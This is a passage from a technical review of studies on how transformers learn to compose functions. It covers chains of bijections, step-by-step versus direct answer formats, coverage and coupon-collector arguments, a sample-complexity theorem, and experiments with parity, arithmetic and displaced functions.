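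Missing pairs of adjacent functions cannot fully explain the failure with two active functions. There are 160 compositions with two active functions, and in 64 of them the functions are adjacent. A training set with all 160 would include every adjacent pair.

Training on pairs was also the condition in which guided accuracy was high but free accuracy was not. This counts against a rule such as "copy after two changes", because a model with that rule would also fail under guidance whenever a third function had to be applied.

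The obvious explanation is that errors accumulate. Even with 95 percent accuracy per step, which looks good under guidance, only about 77 percent of symbols are still correct after five steps.

Mistakes may reduce accuracy more than this multiplication suggests. A model that uses only the latest string can process a wrong string as easily as a right one. But a model may also use the original data tokens or earlier results. After a mistake, these no longer agree with the latest string. The model never sees such a mismatch in training, so it may get the next step wrong too.

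The guided score covers only the last slot, so a model could do well there and badly on the middle slots. Scoring guided generation slot by slot would show whether this happens. For a base-trained model, it would also distinguish a failure to chain functions at all from a tendency to make a few mistakes at every step.

Pruthi and colleagues later found more limited generalization. They trained models on seven-slot compositions with a fixed number of active functions and identities in the remaining slots, then tested them on other numbers of active functions. Step-by-step models did well only near the number they had trained on. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to coverage, because the share of identities changes with the number of active functions. The identity fills one of the seven slots when six functions are active, but four when three are active.

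This suggests that "at least three" is specific to one set-up, so an experimenter with different functions or slots should not rely on it. It does not refute the earlier result, because the experiments differ in several ways. Pruthi and colleagues allow any function in any slot, so their models have to learn each function in many more places. Their network is also smaller, and exact-match scoring makes any decline look steeper.

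### Which compositions the model learns first

Ramesh and colleagues tracked accuracy during training separately for each number of active functions, to see whether models learn single bijections first, then pairs, then longer chains. That order seems natural, and they cite earlier work by Okawa and colleagues (2023) in which models learned two abilities before their combination.

The order in which the model learned to generalize to short and long compositions depended on the training set. With the base set and very few added compositions, it generalized to short compositions before long ones. With 25 random compositions, it improved on long compositions first. With 50, there was no clear order.

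A likely reason is the mix of compositions in the training sets. On average, about 18 of 25 random compositions have four or five active functions, and only one or two have fewer than three. A model trained on such a set mostly sees long compositions and rarely sees a single function among four identities. The number of active functions is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless one also knows what the training set contained.

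The lack of an order at 50 random compositions seems slightly at odds with the finding that a model trained on 50 does poorly on short compositions. Both can be true, because the first concerns the course of training and the second concerns the accuracy reached. Two random draws of 50 lists may also differ enough to affect the results. Repeating the run with several draws would show whether they do.

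### Later experiments with and without combinations

Later studies have made a similar comparison with other tasks. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model from random weights. The prompt gives pairs of numbers x and f(x), and the model must predict f(x) for a new x. The prompt has no task token to identify the function, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

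The base functions were sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x, each multiplied by a random factor. One model trained on these four and one combination, a weighted sum of sin x and sin 2x. The other trained on the same four base functions and sin 3x, so both models saw five kinds of function and the same amount of data.

After 30 to 40 examples in the prompt, both models predicted the base functions almost perfectly. On the six combinations that neither had trained on, the model trained without any combination had an average squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.0017 for the model trained with one. The model trained without any combination did slightly better only on the sum of sin x and cos x.

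The gain was smaller with products in place of sums. After 20 to 30 examples, the average error was 0.021 with no trained product, about 0.007 with one or two, and 0.003 with four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more trained combinations bring better generalization. But these averages include the combinations used in training, a problem they share with the direct-format averages for bijections. On the product of all four functions, which no model had trained on, nearly all the gain came from the first trained product. The error there was 0.052 with no trained product, 0.014 with one, 0.011 with two, and 0.014 with four.

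These results resemble those for the base set with ten added compositions, though adding or multiplying two waves differs from feeding one function's output into another. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on chains of absolute-value and quadratic functions and saw the same pattern. The model could learn chains from examples in the prompt only if fine-tuning had included some chains.

The task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) is a closer match, though the model is not. Yuan, Chen and colleagues gave 25 string functions meaningless names and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until it could apply each one from its name alone. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers without prescribing the reasoning in between. This second stage used only some of the functions, and the test used the others.

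| Functions in the chain | Accuracy after reinforcement learning on single functions | Accuracy after reinforcement learning on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | near zero | about 30% |
| 4 | near zero | about 15% |

The model whose training included single functions reached about 90 percent accuracy on them but stayed below 25 percent on pairs. Accumulating errors cannot explain this gap. If each function succeeds 90 percent of the time and errors are independent, about 81 percent of pairs and 73 percent of triples should be correct. One function's outputs may be harder inputs for the next than the single-function test strings, but they are unlikely to explain so large a difference. Like the base-trained transformer, this model learned the individual functions but mostly failed to compose them.

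The two studies differ on which kind of training helps. For Ramesh and colleagues, ordinary next-token prediction with a few compositions is enough. When Yuan and colleagues trained Llama by next-token prediction on its own correct solutions for pairs, accuracy on triples rose by less than one percentage point. Yuan and colleagues also test on functions absent from the composed training data, but that can hardly be the full explanation if the base set with ten added compositions also leaves a function or two out of the composed lists. The form of the answers may matter more, because the small transformer always writes one string per slot in a fixed layout, while Llama must determine in free text which function comes first and what to pass to the next one.

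Other recent work mostly agrees that training on single skills is not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy above 69 percent on each but helped little on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills does not reliably improve composed tasks. Zhang and colleagues saw a small effect of the first kind when they trained LLaMA-2 to call software tools. Training on examples with several tools raised accuracy from 24 to 29 percent on multi-tool tasks and from 28.1 to 28.9 percent on single-tool tasks. Such transfer to simpler cases is not automatic, since the transformer trained on 50 random compositions did poorly on short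 lists.

Researchers still disagree about how much composition a model must have seen before reinforcement learning can help. In *Select and Improve* (2026), each task is a chain of small calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped substantially if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, and not at all if it had included only single calculations. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to compose after fine-tuning on single functions. However, their model, Llama, had presumably met many nested functions in its original training data, so it may already have had some ability to compose. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, avoid that uncertainty by using a transformer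 whose pretraining data they know completely. Reinforcement learning enabled it to solve held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts, but its pretraining data already consisted of chains of simple symbol replacements.

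## How many trained compositions are enough

To find out how many compositions a step-by-step model needs, Ramesh and colleagues trained it on random sets of 5 to 70 in-order compositions, in steps of 5. They tracked its average accuracy on all 3,125 compositions during training. Overall, they conclude that 30 to 100 trained compositions, 1 to 3 percent of the total, are enough for almost perfect accuracy.

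This range is only a rough guide. The sweep's results are training curves, with no list of final accuracies. In one place Ramesh and colleagues give the lower end as 31, which is the size of the base set plus ten compositions. That figure may therefore come from a set that was certain to include every function, whereas a random set can miss some.

Every training set in the sweep has 100,000 sequences, so each composition gets 20,000 strings when there are 5 compositions and about 1,400 when there are 70. On average, each function appears in about a fifth of the sequences in both cases. Any gain from adding compositions must therefore come from variety, which includes covering functions that a smaller set happened to miss.

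The number of compositions needed also depends on the network. Ramesh and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on 50 random compositions. One layer was enough to compose, while very deep networks did worse, probably because they are harder to train. Width mattered more than depth. Their hand-constructed weights need 210 hidden units, but trained networks needed about 500. Networks that were too narrow could not fit the training data.

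Pruthi and colleagues provide an indirect check with six bijections applied in any order. In one experiment, they made the sampling of training compositions increasingly uneven, which reduced the number of different compositions from 360 to 50. To separate the effect of unevenness from the effect of having fewer compositions, they also trained models on equally small sets drawn evenly. For bijections, having fewer compositions accounted for almost none of the lost accuracy. This implies that step-by-step models stayed close to perfect with about 50 of the 720 orders, even under exact-match scoring. Fifty is 7 percent of 720 but under 2 percent of 3,125, so the two studies agree better on the number of compositions than on the share.

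### The coupon-collector argument

Ramesh and colleagues explain numbers of this size with the coupon collector's problem. A collector receives one random coupon at a time and wants all F kinds. When i kinds are still missing, the next coupon is new with probability i/F, so the average wait is F/i draws. Adding up the waits gives

$$F\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1F\right),$$

which grows like F log F. For 20 kinds, it comes to about 72 draws.

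In the step-by-step format, each composition supplies L draws in the coupon-collector problem, one function for each slot. The model therefore needs on the order of (F log F)/L compositions, or about 14 for 20 functions and five slots.

For the direct format, Ramesh and colleagues assume that the model must learn every function separately for each step, in a different layer each time. That makes L separate collections, each of which gains only one coupon per composition, and the model has to wait for the slowest. The number of compositions is then on the order of F log F, which is L times as many. With 20 functions and five slots, it is roughly 100. (The published bound on this waiting time leaves out a factor of F in one term, but the order of growth is right.)

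The argument makes strong simplifying assumptions: training compositions are drawn uniformly at random, attention always selects the right function, and one composition containing a function is enough to learn it. A step-by-step model that has learned a function in one slot can use it in every other slot. Under these assumptions, the model can fail only if a function never appears in the training compositions.

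The factor of L also depends on the experiment's design. When every function has its own slot, as in the main experiment, a direct-format model needs each function in only one layer. Training then has to cover the same 20 functions in both formats, so the argument predicts the same threshold for both. But direct-format models fail even with 2,000 compositions.

When all slots offer the same four functions, a step-by-step model should need far fewer compositions, because two or three random compositions usually contain all four functions. Ramesh and colleagues give the same range of about 31 to 100 for this version, but that does not show that fewer would fail. Training on three compositions would be a good test of whether a model can learn a function in one slot and use it in another.

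### What coverage predicts for the sweep

Ramesh and colleagues do not apply the coupon argument to their own sweep. A given function fills its slot in a fifth of all in-order compositions, so it is missing from n random ones with probability 0.8ⁿ. The figures below are calculated, not measured. A list counts as covered if each of its five entries, including identities, appeared in the same slot during training.

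| Random compositions | Functions unseen, of 20 | Chance that all 20 appear | Share of the 3,125 lists covered | Neighbouring active pairs unseen, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 | under 0.1% | 14% | 52 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 8% | 57% | 43 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 79% | 94% | 28 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 98% | 99% | 19 |
| 50 | under 0.001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8 |

On average, it takes about 17 random compositions for all 20 functions to appear. This is slightly more than the 14 from the general formula, because some slots hold the identity and each slot's full set of functions has to appear in that slot.

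If one function is missing from the training compositions, it still occurs in a fifth of all lists. If the model is at chance on those lists, its average accuracy cannot exceed 82 percent. Two random sets of 20 compositions could therefore give quite different results, so experimenters should check which functions each set contains before comparing the curves.

If missing functions were the only obstacle, average accuracy would be about 22 percent with 5 compositions, 61 percent with 10 and 95 percent with 20. Ramesh and colleagues report a range that starts at around 30 compositions. Coverage alone therefore gives roughly the right scale, but the threshold it predicts may be somewhat low.

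However, coverage can't be the whole explanation, since models trained on the base set fail to compose even though it includes every function in its slot. The coupon argument can't explain this failure because one of its premises is that the model applies the right function to the right string at every step.

Variety may help the model learn which task token to use. Suppose training contained only five lists, with each slot's five options appearing once each. Any one task token would then identify the whole list, so the model could use the first token to choose the third function. That method would fail on most new lists, even though it works on every training list.

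With more lists, such rules start to fail in training. Among 30 random lists, about 17 pairs agree in any two given slots, and most of these pairs differ in a third. A model that chose the third function from the tokens in those two slots would therefore make many mistakes. A rule that used all four of the other tokens would still almost always work, because on average fewer than one pair agrees in four given slots. So 30 lists rule out many simple alternatives but do not force the model to use the right token. This would also fit the result that LSTMs can memorize 50 lists without learning to compose, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody has tested which tokens a model relies on as the number of lists grows.

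The last column of the table confirms that a model does not need to be trained on every pair of neighbouring active functions. If it did, a model trained on 50 random lists could handle only about 70 percent of all lists.

### A theorem about D tasks and Dᵀ tasks

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, turn a similar counting argument into a theorem. A task in their setting is a chain of T steps, each using one of D operations, so there are Dᵀ tasks. The prompt contains worked examples of the task instead of task tokens, and the learner has to infer the operations from the examples.

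The training tasks are n independent, uniform random draws, with

$$n \ge D\ln(100\,D\,T).$$

The theorem guarantees that some learning procedure can then identify every operation in a new task with at least 98 percent probability. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of training tasks grows as D, while the number of tasks the learner can solve grows as Dᵀ.

The guarantee requires the learner to have a finite list of candidate operations for each step and unlimited examples of each training task. Every wrong candidate must differ detectably from the right one. Any two real operations must also differ by at least a fixed amount c, whatever the earlier steps were. This difference is measured as total variation distance, which for deterministic functions is the share of inputs on which their results differ. The prompt must contain at least 2 ln(100Tn)/c² examples of the new task.

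Bijections easily meet the condition on c. Two different bijections on ten symbols agree on at most eight, so they give different results on at least 74 percent of random strings of six. Applying other bijections first does not change this, because they lose no information. Functions that lose information can violate the condition. For example, once a string has been reduced to its most frequent letter, sorting it gives the same result as leaving it alone.

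The first part of the proof shows that the training tasks probably include every operation at every step. A given operation is missing from a given step with probability (1 − 1/D)ⁿ. There are DT combinations of operation and step, so the probability that any of them is missing is at most

$$DT\left(1-\frac1D\right)^n < DT\,e^{-n/D}\le 0.01.$$

The rest of the proof describes the learner, which identifies the operation at each step of each training task and keeps a separate list of operations for each step. For a new task, it goes through the steps in order and chooses the operation from each step's list that best fits the examples.

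This learner is designed for tasks that consist of separate steps whose operations can be combined freely. It would therefore succeed with the base set, which includes every option in every slot, although a transformer trained on that set does not learn to compose. The theorem's conditions guarantee that the training data contain enough information to solve every task, but not that gradient descent will find the solution.

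### Parity, arithmetic and translation

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested whether real transformers come close to this number. Their main task was parity. The input is a string of d bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of k secret positions hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. The written-out steps update the parity one secret position at a time. If the input is 1011 and the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the steps are 1, 0, 1. Each step has d possible operations, one for each position, so D is d and T is k. Without the steps, every set of secret positions is a separate operation, and the theorem does not reduce the number of sets needed in training.

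A small three-layer GPT-2 model was trained from random weights with 40 examples in each prompt. With 15 bits, 122 training tasks were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy on new tasks, whether there were three secret positions (455 possible tasks) or seven (6,435). As the number of bits, d, varied between 10 and 20, the number of training tasks needed grew roughly as d ln d. A simple classifier could predict the secret position for each step from the model's internal vectors with 91 to 100 percent accuracy, which suggests that the model identifies the operations one by one.

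Without written-out steps, accuracy on new tasks stayed only slightly above chance, no matter how many tasks the model trained on. But with 10 bits and two secret positions, a model trained this way also had trouble with new inputs on its training tasks, especially as the number of tasks grew. Its failure on new tasks is therefore weak evidence about composition in particular.

In the arithmetic task, the model combines a row of bits from left to right, using either addition or multiplication at each step. With 25 operations there are about 33 million possible tasks, and training on a few hundred was enough. In the translation task, the model translates a word through a chain of languages, such as English to French to German. There are about a million possible chains, and training on a few hundred was again enough.

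The table compares the theorem's number with the number of training tasks in each experiment. It also includes the two experiments with bijections, although their prompts name the functions.

| Experiment | D | T | All compositions | D ln(100DT) | Enough in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-order bijections, Ramesh and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 39 | about 30 to 100 |
| Orders of six bijections, Pruthi and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 720 | 49 | about 50 |
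| Parity, 15 bits and 7 secret positions | 15 | 7 | 6,435 | 139 | 122 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 25 | 33 million | 17 | a few hundred |
| Translation | 4 | 10 | 1 million | 33 | a few hundred |

The first three rows agree surprisingly well, given that the theorem describes an ideal learner and the second and third experiments do not quite meet its conditions. A list that uses each function once, or a set of secret positions in increasing order, is not a series of independent choices. The match is only approximate, because none of these experiments shows that fewer trained compositions would not be enough.

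The models in the last two rows trained on roughly ten or more times as many tasks as the theorem requires. Abedsoltan and colleagues emphasize how the number of training tasks needed grows, and for arithmetic this growth matches the theorem. For translation, it matches as the number of languages increases, but the number of tasks grows linearly with the length of the chain, not logarithmically. They suggest that mistakes accumulate over longer chains, so each step has to be more accurate.

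The translation task is also a weaker test of composition than a chain of bijections. Each word depends only on the meaning and the target language, so a model that writes one word in the wrong language can still get the next one right. With bijections, a wrong intermediate result almost always leads to a wrong answer.

### When the training tasks are not random

The theorem assumes that training tasks are drawn at random, and Abedsoltan and colleagues show that training on many tasks doesn't make up for a non-random selection. They used parity with ten bits and three secret positions, which makes 120 tasks. In one experiment, they removed every task whose second secret position was 5, leaving 100 training tasks, more than the 80 the theorem requires. Accuracy on the 20 removed tasks was 45.6 percent, about chance, even though position 5 still appeared in training as the first or third secret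 position.

Another experiment removed the 8 tasks that use both position 4 and position 6 from training. This time, accuracy on the removed tasks was 96.2 percent. The remaining training tasks still used each position at the steps where the test needed it, but never both in the same task. As with neighbouring bijections, the model could combine two operations that it had never seen together.

A training set that works and one that fails can both cover 83 percent of the tasks, so reporting only that percentage would miss the difference. A random draw of this size is very unlikely to leave out an option completely, but training data from other sources may well do so.

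### Training on one to three compositions

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about written-out steps. They too train transformers from random weights on chains of invertible functions, but use only two. "Rotate" replaces every letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter of the string to the end. Rotating ABCD gives NOPQ, and shifting that gives OPQN.

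Two functions make four compositions of length two. Zhao and colleagues trained on one, two or three of them and tested on another. They scored the intermediate step and the final answer separately, by exact match:

| Trained compositions | Held-out composition | Intermediate step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
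| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

The models seem to have repeated a trained composition in each case. A model that carries out "shift–rotate" when given "shift–shift" gets the first step right and the second wrong. A model that carries out "rotate–shift" when given "shift–rotate" gets the intermediate step wrong but the answer right, because these two functions give the same result in either order. The two perfect scores are therefore an example of composition equivalence, and Zhao and colleagues cite them as evidence of pattern matching.

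Models trained only on "rotate–rotate" scored zero on every composition that included a shift. They had never seen a shift, so this result is not evidence that they cannot compose functions they have learned.

The first two rows are more informative. The models fail almost completely there, even though they trained on three of the four compositions. That is 75 percent of the set, far more than the 1 to 3 percent that was enough for Ramesh and colleagues. Coverage is also complete, since both functions appear in both slots.

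This result is consistent with a threshold of a few dozen compositions, since three is far below it, but it rules out any general rule based on the share of compositions. With only three lists, a model can easily learn which output belongs to which list. In the first row, it needs to apply "shift" in the second step for just one list, and it can treat that list as an exception. With 30 or more lists and several functions per slot, such exceptions become much harder to memorize.

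Zhao and colleagues found similar behaviour in models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, so a larger network does not seem to make up for the lack of variety. But they did not test whether the failures disappear with more functions. Random lookup tables would suit that test better than more rotations, because rotations give the same result in any order, so many lists would be equivalent.

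Models quickly learned a held-out composition once it made up about 0.015 percent of the fine-tuning data, so they need very little data to correct the mistake. However, that composition is then no longer held out, and because there are only four in total, no others are left for testing whether the model has learned to compose.

Zhao and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much the test error can exceed the training error, which grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. When the test compositions are held out, no test prompt occurs in training, so the distance is at its maximum of 1 and the bound allows any error. The distance is also 1 in the experiments with a few dozen compositions, where models succeed, so it can't explain why one model composes and another does not.

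### Compositions and examples per composition

The number of compositions is easy to confuse with the amount of data. A second version of the theorem by Abedsoltan and colleagues separates them. If training contains n tasks with m examples each, and the prompt contains ℓ examples of the new task, the probability of failure is at most

$$DT\,e^{-n/D} + nT\,e^{-c^2\ell/2} + nTH\,e^{-r^2m/2}.$$

Here H is the number of candidate operations per step, and r is the smallest difference between a right and a wrong candidate. The first term is the risk that training missed an operation, which only more tasks can reduce. The middle term concerns the examples in the prompt, which are unnecessary when task tokens name the functions. The last term is the risk of misidentifying an operation in training, which more examples of each task reduce.

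For the in-order bijections, if training contained 39 compositions, about 90 examples of each would reduce the last term to 1 percent. This guarantee is conservative for an ideal learner, but a network trained by gradient descent may need more examples. Every set in the sweep by Ramesh and colleagues has at least 1,400 examples per composition, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain failure there.

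Pruthi and colleagues varied the two quantities separately, using lists of six functions. Step-by-step models needed fewer training compositions with relative position information (how far apart two tokens are) than with a learned vector for each absolute position, so a threshold measured with one kind of position information may not hold for the other. On the string operations, step-by-step models needed fewer training compositions than direct-format models.

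Step-by-step models again needed less data than direct-format models when the number of examples per composition varied. For bijections, this is because one step-by-step sequence with six functions and six letters contains 36 table entries, six for each function. About 20 such sequences are enough to cover all six tables in full, whichever lists they come from. A direct-format sequence contains only six entries of one composed table. Covering that table in full takes about 15 sequences, so covering the tables for all 576 training compositions takes more than 8,000.

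However, more examples helped direct-format models apply the trained compositions of bijections to new strings, but did not help them with held-out compositions.

Most of these experiments fix the total amount of data and divide it among the compositions, so adding compositions leaves fewer examples of each. With 100,000 sequences, this hardly matters for a few dozen compositions, but with smaller data sets it could make extra compositions look useless or harmful. To measure the threshold, an experimenter would vary the number of compositions and the amount of data independently, draw several random sets of compositions at each size, and record which functions each set includes.

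## Functions that training shows only in some slots

In the main experiment, a few dozen training compositions are enough for the model to generalize to unseen ones, but only if the functions are listed in order. Each function always appears in its own slot during training, so the model never has to apply it in another. Ramesh and colleagues also tested known functions in slots where training had not shown them.

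### Displacement

The displacement of a composition is the number of slots that hold a function belonging to another slot. The identity belongs everywhere, so it never adds to the count. Suppose f belongs to the second slot and g to the fourth:

| List | Displacement |
|---|---|
| id f id g id | 0 |
| id f g id id | 1 |
| id g id f id | 2 |

Displacement is a Hamming distance, the number of places in which two sequences differ. The entries of "id g id f id" belong to slots 1, 4, 3, 2 and 5. This order differs from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in two places, so the displacement is 2.

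Displacement measures how unfamiliar the arrangement of a prompt is. The function the prompt computes may still have appeared in training, since "id f g id id" is equivalent to "id f id g id".

Each slot has four functions of its own and 16 that belong to other slots. Of the 4,084,101 possible lists, 99.9 percent contain at least one function outside its own slot, and most contain four or five.

### Six training sets

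Ramesh and colleagues trained step-by-step models on six mixtures of base, in-order and out-of-order compositions. They scored the models separately for each combination of displacement and number of active functions, on up to 1,000 lists each. Chance is 10 percent. The last column below is calculated from their scores, weighted by the number of lists each combination contains.

| Training compositions | 5 active, none displaced | 5 active, 1 displaced | 5 active, all displaced | 1 active, displaced | All 4 million lists |
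|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 base | 11% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| 21 base, 10 in-order | 88% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| 100 in-order | 100% | 11% | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| 100 out-of-order | 32% | 32% | 30% | 61% | 31% |
| 21 base, 100 out-of-order | 69% | 65% | 42% | 81% | 50% |
| 21 base, 10 in-order, 100 out-of-order | 74% | 68% | 48% | 83% | 56% |

When training includes no out-of-order lists, moving a single function to the wrong slot lowers the model's accuracy to about chance. The model trained on 100 in-order compositions gets every in-order list right, but it scores 13 percent when the prompt contains one function in the wrong slot and four identities. It applies the same function perfectly in its usual slot, so training on an equivalent list does not help here.

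Adding 100 out-of-order lists raises per-token accuracy far above chance, but only to about 50%. The claim of partial generalization to nearly 4 million functions refers only to this level of accuracy.

Adding 100 out-of-order lists to the base set and the ten in-order lists also lowers accuracy on in-order lists of five active functions, from 88 to 74 percent. Each composition then gets fewer of the 100,000 sequences, but that is unlikely to explain the drop, since 100 in-order compositions with about 1,000 sequences each gave perfect scores.

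With the largest mixture, accuracy falls steadily as the number of displaced functions grows. Accumulating errors are enough to explain this. The calculated row below shows the accuracy expected if the model applies each displaced function correctly to 86 percent of symbols and each mistake is equally likely to produce any of the nine wrong symbols.

| Active functions, all displaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
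|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 83% | 74% | 64% | 57% | 48% |
| Calculated | 86% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 49% |

Longer lists thus seem harder for this model only because they give it more chances to make a mistake. The averages cannot show whether it makes occasional mistakes with every function or handles most perfectly and fails on a few.

### Why 100 out-of-order lists are too few

Each slot has 21 options in an out-of-order list and five in an in-order list. If the 100 lists are uniform random draws, then on average each option appears in each slot about five times, and fewer than one of the 105 option-slot combinations is missing. Missing combinations can therefore explain little of the failure.

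Five appearances may be too few. With 25 random in-order lists, each option also appears in its slot about five times, and average accuracy on in-order lists was 75 percent, compared with 98 percent with 50 lists. By this count, the out-of-order experiment would need at least 200 lists for a fair comparison. The theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues gives a similar number, about 195 for 21 options and five slots.

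But each function appears about 24 times in the 100 lists, so if the model learned one table per function and used it in every slot, it would have far more practice than this. The model's low score suggests that it learns functions largely separately for each slot.

The version of the experiment in which all slots offer the same four functions also suggests that practice in one slot helps little with the others. In this version, 25 random lists show each function about 25 times in all, compared with five times when every slot has its own functions. If practice carried over, the shared version should be much easier, but Ramesh and colleagues report 72 percent accuracy for it and 75 percent for the other. These may be single runs, and something else, such as learning which task token to use, could also be limiting both models.

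### Reading the task token by position

The hand-constructed weights of Ramesh and colleagues use position to find the next function. Every position has a code, and the position that outputs the result of step i has the same code as slot i. Attention compares only these codes, so at step i it copies whichever task token is in slot i.

This model would handle displaced functions perfectly, because its MLP uses the same lookup table at every step. Reading by position is therefore not enough to cause the failure. In trained models, the failure probably arises after they find the token, when they use it.

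The construction keeps position codes in a separate part of each vector, but nanoGPT, like many transformers, adds the position vector to the token vector, so later layers receive a mixture of the two. If g appears only in the fourth slot during training, a hidden unit can learn to respond either to g in any slot or only to g in the fourth slot. The training loss is the same in both cases, but a unit that learned the second pattern may not respond when g moves to the first slot.

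After training on in-order compositions only, functions that share a slot also have similar learned token vectors, so describing the task tokens as orthogonal is not entirely accurate. To find the function for step four, for example, such a network might look for any token that usually appears in slot four, instead of the token currently there.

These explanations predict different mistakes. Given "id g id f id", a model that selects functions by kind would apply f at step two and g at step four, as if they were in their usual slots. A model that selects by position but cannot use the displaced token would write wrong strings at both steps. This is easy to check because the step-by-step format includes the intermediate results.

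### Measuring coverage

Displacement describes a single list. To compare whole data sets, Pruthi and colleagues measure how much the frequency of each function in each slot differs between training and test:

$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_a P_{\text{test}}(T_j=a)\log\frac{P_{\text{test}}(T_j=a)}{P_{\text{train}}(T_j=a)}$$

Here $T_j$ is the function in slot j, and k is the number of slots. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is large when a function is common in a slot in the test but was rare there in training, and infinite if training never showed it there. $D_{\text{pair}}$, the measure for neighbouring functions, makes the same comparison for ordered pairs, pooled over all slots. (*The Coverage Principle* uses "coverage" differently, for the set of inputs that one can reach from the training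 inputs by exchanging equivalent fragments.)

An example with two functions, f and g, and three slots shows how the measures work. Suppose training contains "f f g", "f g f", "f g g" and "g f g" equally often, and the test contains "g f f" and "g g f".

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of g in slot 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Share of g in slot 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of g in slot 3 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Pair f f | 1/8 | 1/4 |
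| Pair f g | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pair g f | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Pair g g | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Every test list has g in slot 1, but only a quarter of the training lists do, so the divergence in that slot is ln 4, or 1.39. The divergence is the same in slot 3, where every test list has f, and it is zero in slot 2. The average over the three slots is $D_{\text{pos}}$ = 0.92. Every pair in the test is twice as common there as in training, so $D_{\text{pair}}$ is ln 2, or 0.69.

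Dropping "g f g" from training leaves no list with g in slot 1, and $D_{\text{pos}}$ becomes infinite. But $D_{\text{pair}}$ rises only to 0.75, because the remaining lists still contain every pair in the test. A data set can therefore look good on one measure and fail on the other.

### What happens as the gap grows

Pruthi and colleagues create gaps by favouring three of the six functions in each slot during training and the other three in the test. The favoured set changes from slot to slot. A bias setting α controls the strength. In training, the favoured functions have weight 1 + 10α and the others 1 − 0.95α, and in the test these weights are reversed. At α = 0.5, a favoured function is about 11 times as likely as the others, and $D_{\text{pos}}$ is about 2.0. At α = 1, it is 220 times as likely, and $D_{\text{pos}}$ is about 5.3. (These figures follow from the weights alone. The actual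 lists differ somewhat, because each must use every function once and no list may be in both sets.)

Accuracy falls steadily as this gap in frequency grows, and it falls faster for the string operations, where equivalent compositions encourage shortcuts. In the earlier result on displacement, training either showed a function in a slot or never did, but functions that are merely rare in a slot also cause errors. Abedsoltan and colleagues tested the extreme case in their parity experiment by removing one option from one step, and accuracy was also about chance.

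Step-by-step models with absolute position encodings lose more accuracy than those with relative encodings, particularly on bijections. Relative encodings probably do better because they only adjust the attention scores and add nothing to the token vectors, so the MLP is less likely to tie a function's table to a slot.

But relative encodings do not make all slots alike. In the layout of Ramesh and colleagues, the first task token is 11 places before the first symbol it affects, and this distance grows by five with each later task token, so the model still has to learn a different distance for every step. Only the distance to the corresponding symbol in the latest string stays the same, at six. Repeating the displacement test with relative encodings would show how much of the failure comes from the encoding.

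### Why bijections tolerate unfamiliar neighbours

For bijections, shifts in how often neighbouring pairs occur have little effect on accuracy until the pairs are almost absent from training. Accuracy on string operations falls before pairs become that rare.

The difference probably comes from the strings that each function receives. A bijection turns random strings into other random strings, so b receives the same kind of string whatever function came before it, and an unfamiliar pair changes only the task tokens in the prompt. Filter leaves only vowels, so when a model trained on sort after shift has to apply sort after filter, the strings that sort receives may be much less like those in training.

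Even pairs missing from training need not cause failure. When each list has only two functions, every held-out list is a missing pair. Pruthi and colleagues still found near-perfect accuracy on held-out lists for step-by-step models trained on 24 of the 30 ordered pairs of bijections.

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) also reports threshold effects, in small transformers that follow simple composed commands. It measures how well one can predict the model's internal vector for a phrase from the vectors for its parts. Below a certain level of coverage, the prediction error rises sharply and accuracy on new combinations falls. The number of layers makes little difference. The tasks differ from chains of bijections, so the threshold itself is unlikely to carry over.

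### Compositions with more or fewer active functions

Changing the number of active functions also changes coverage, even if every list has the same number of slots. Pruthi and colleagues give this as the main reason their step-by-step models did poorly on seven-slot lists when the number of active functions was far from the number used in training. Direct-format models failed completely on bijections in this test.

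The following table shows how the data change for a model trained with six active functions. The values are calculated assuming that all arrangements are equally common and no list repeats an active function.

| Active functions in the test | Slots with the identity | $D_{\text{pos}}$ | Lists with neighbouring identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 29% | 0.07 | 29% |
| 4 | 43% | 0.24 | 71% |
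| 3 | 57% | 0.50 | 97% |
| 2 | 71% | 0.84 | 100% |
| 1 | 86% | 1.28 | 100% |

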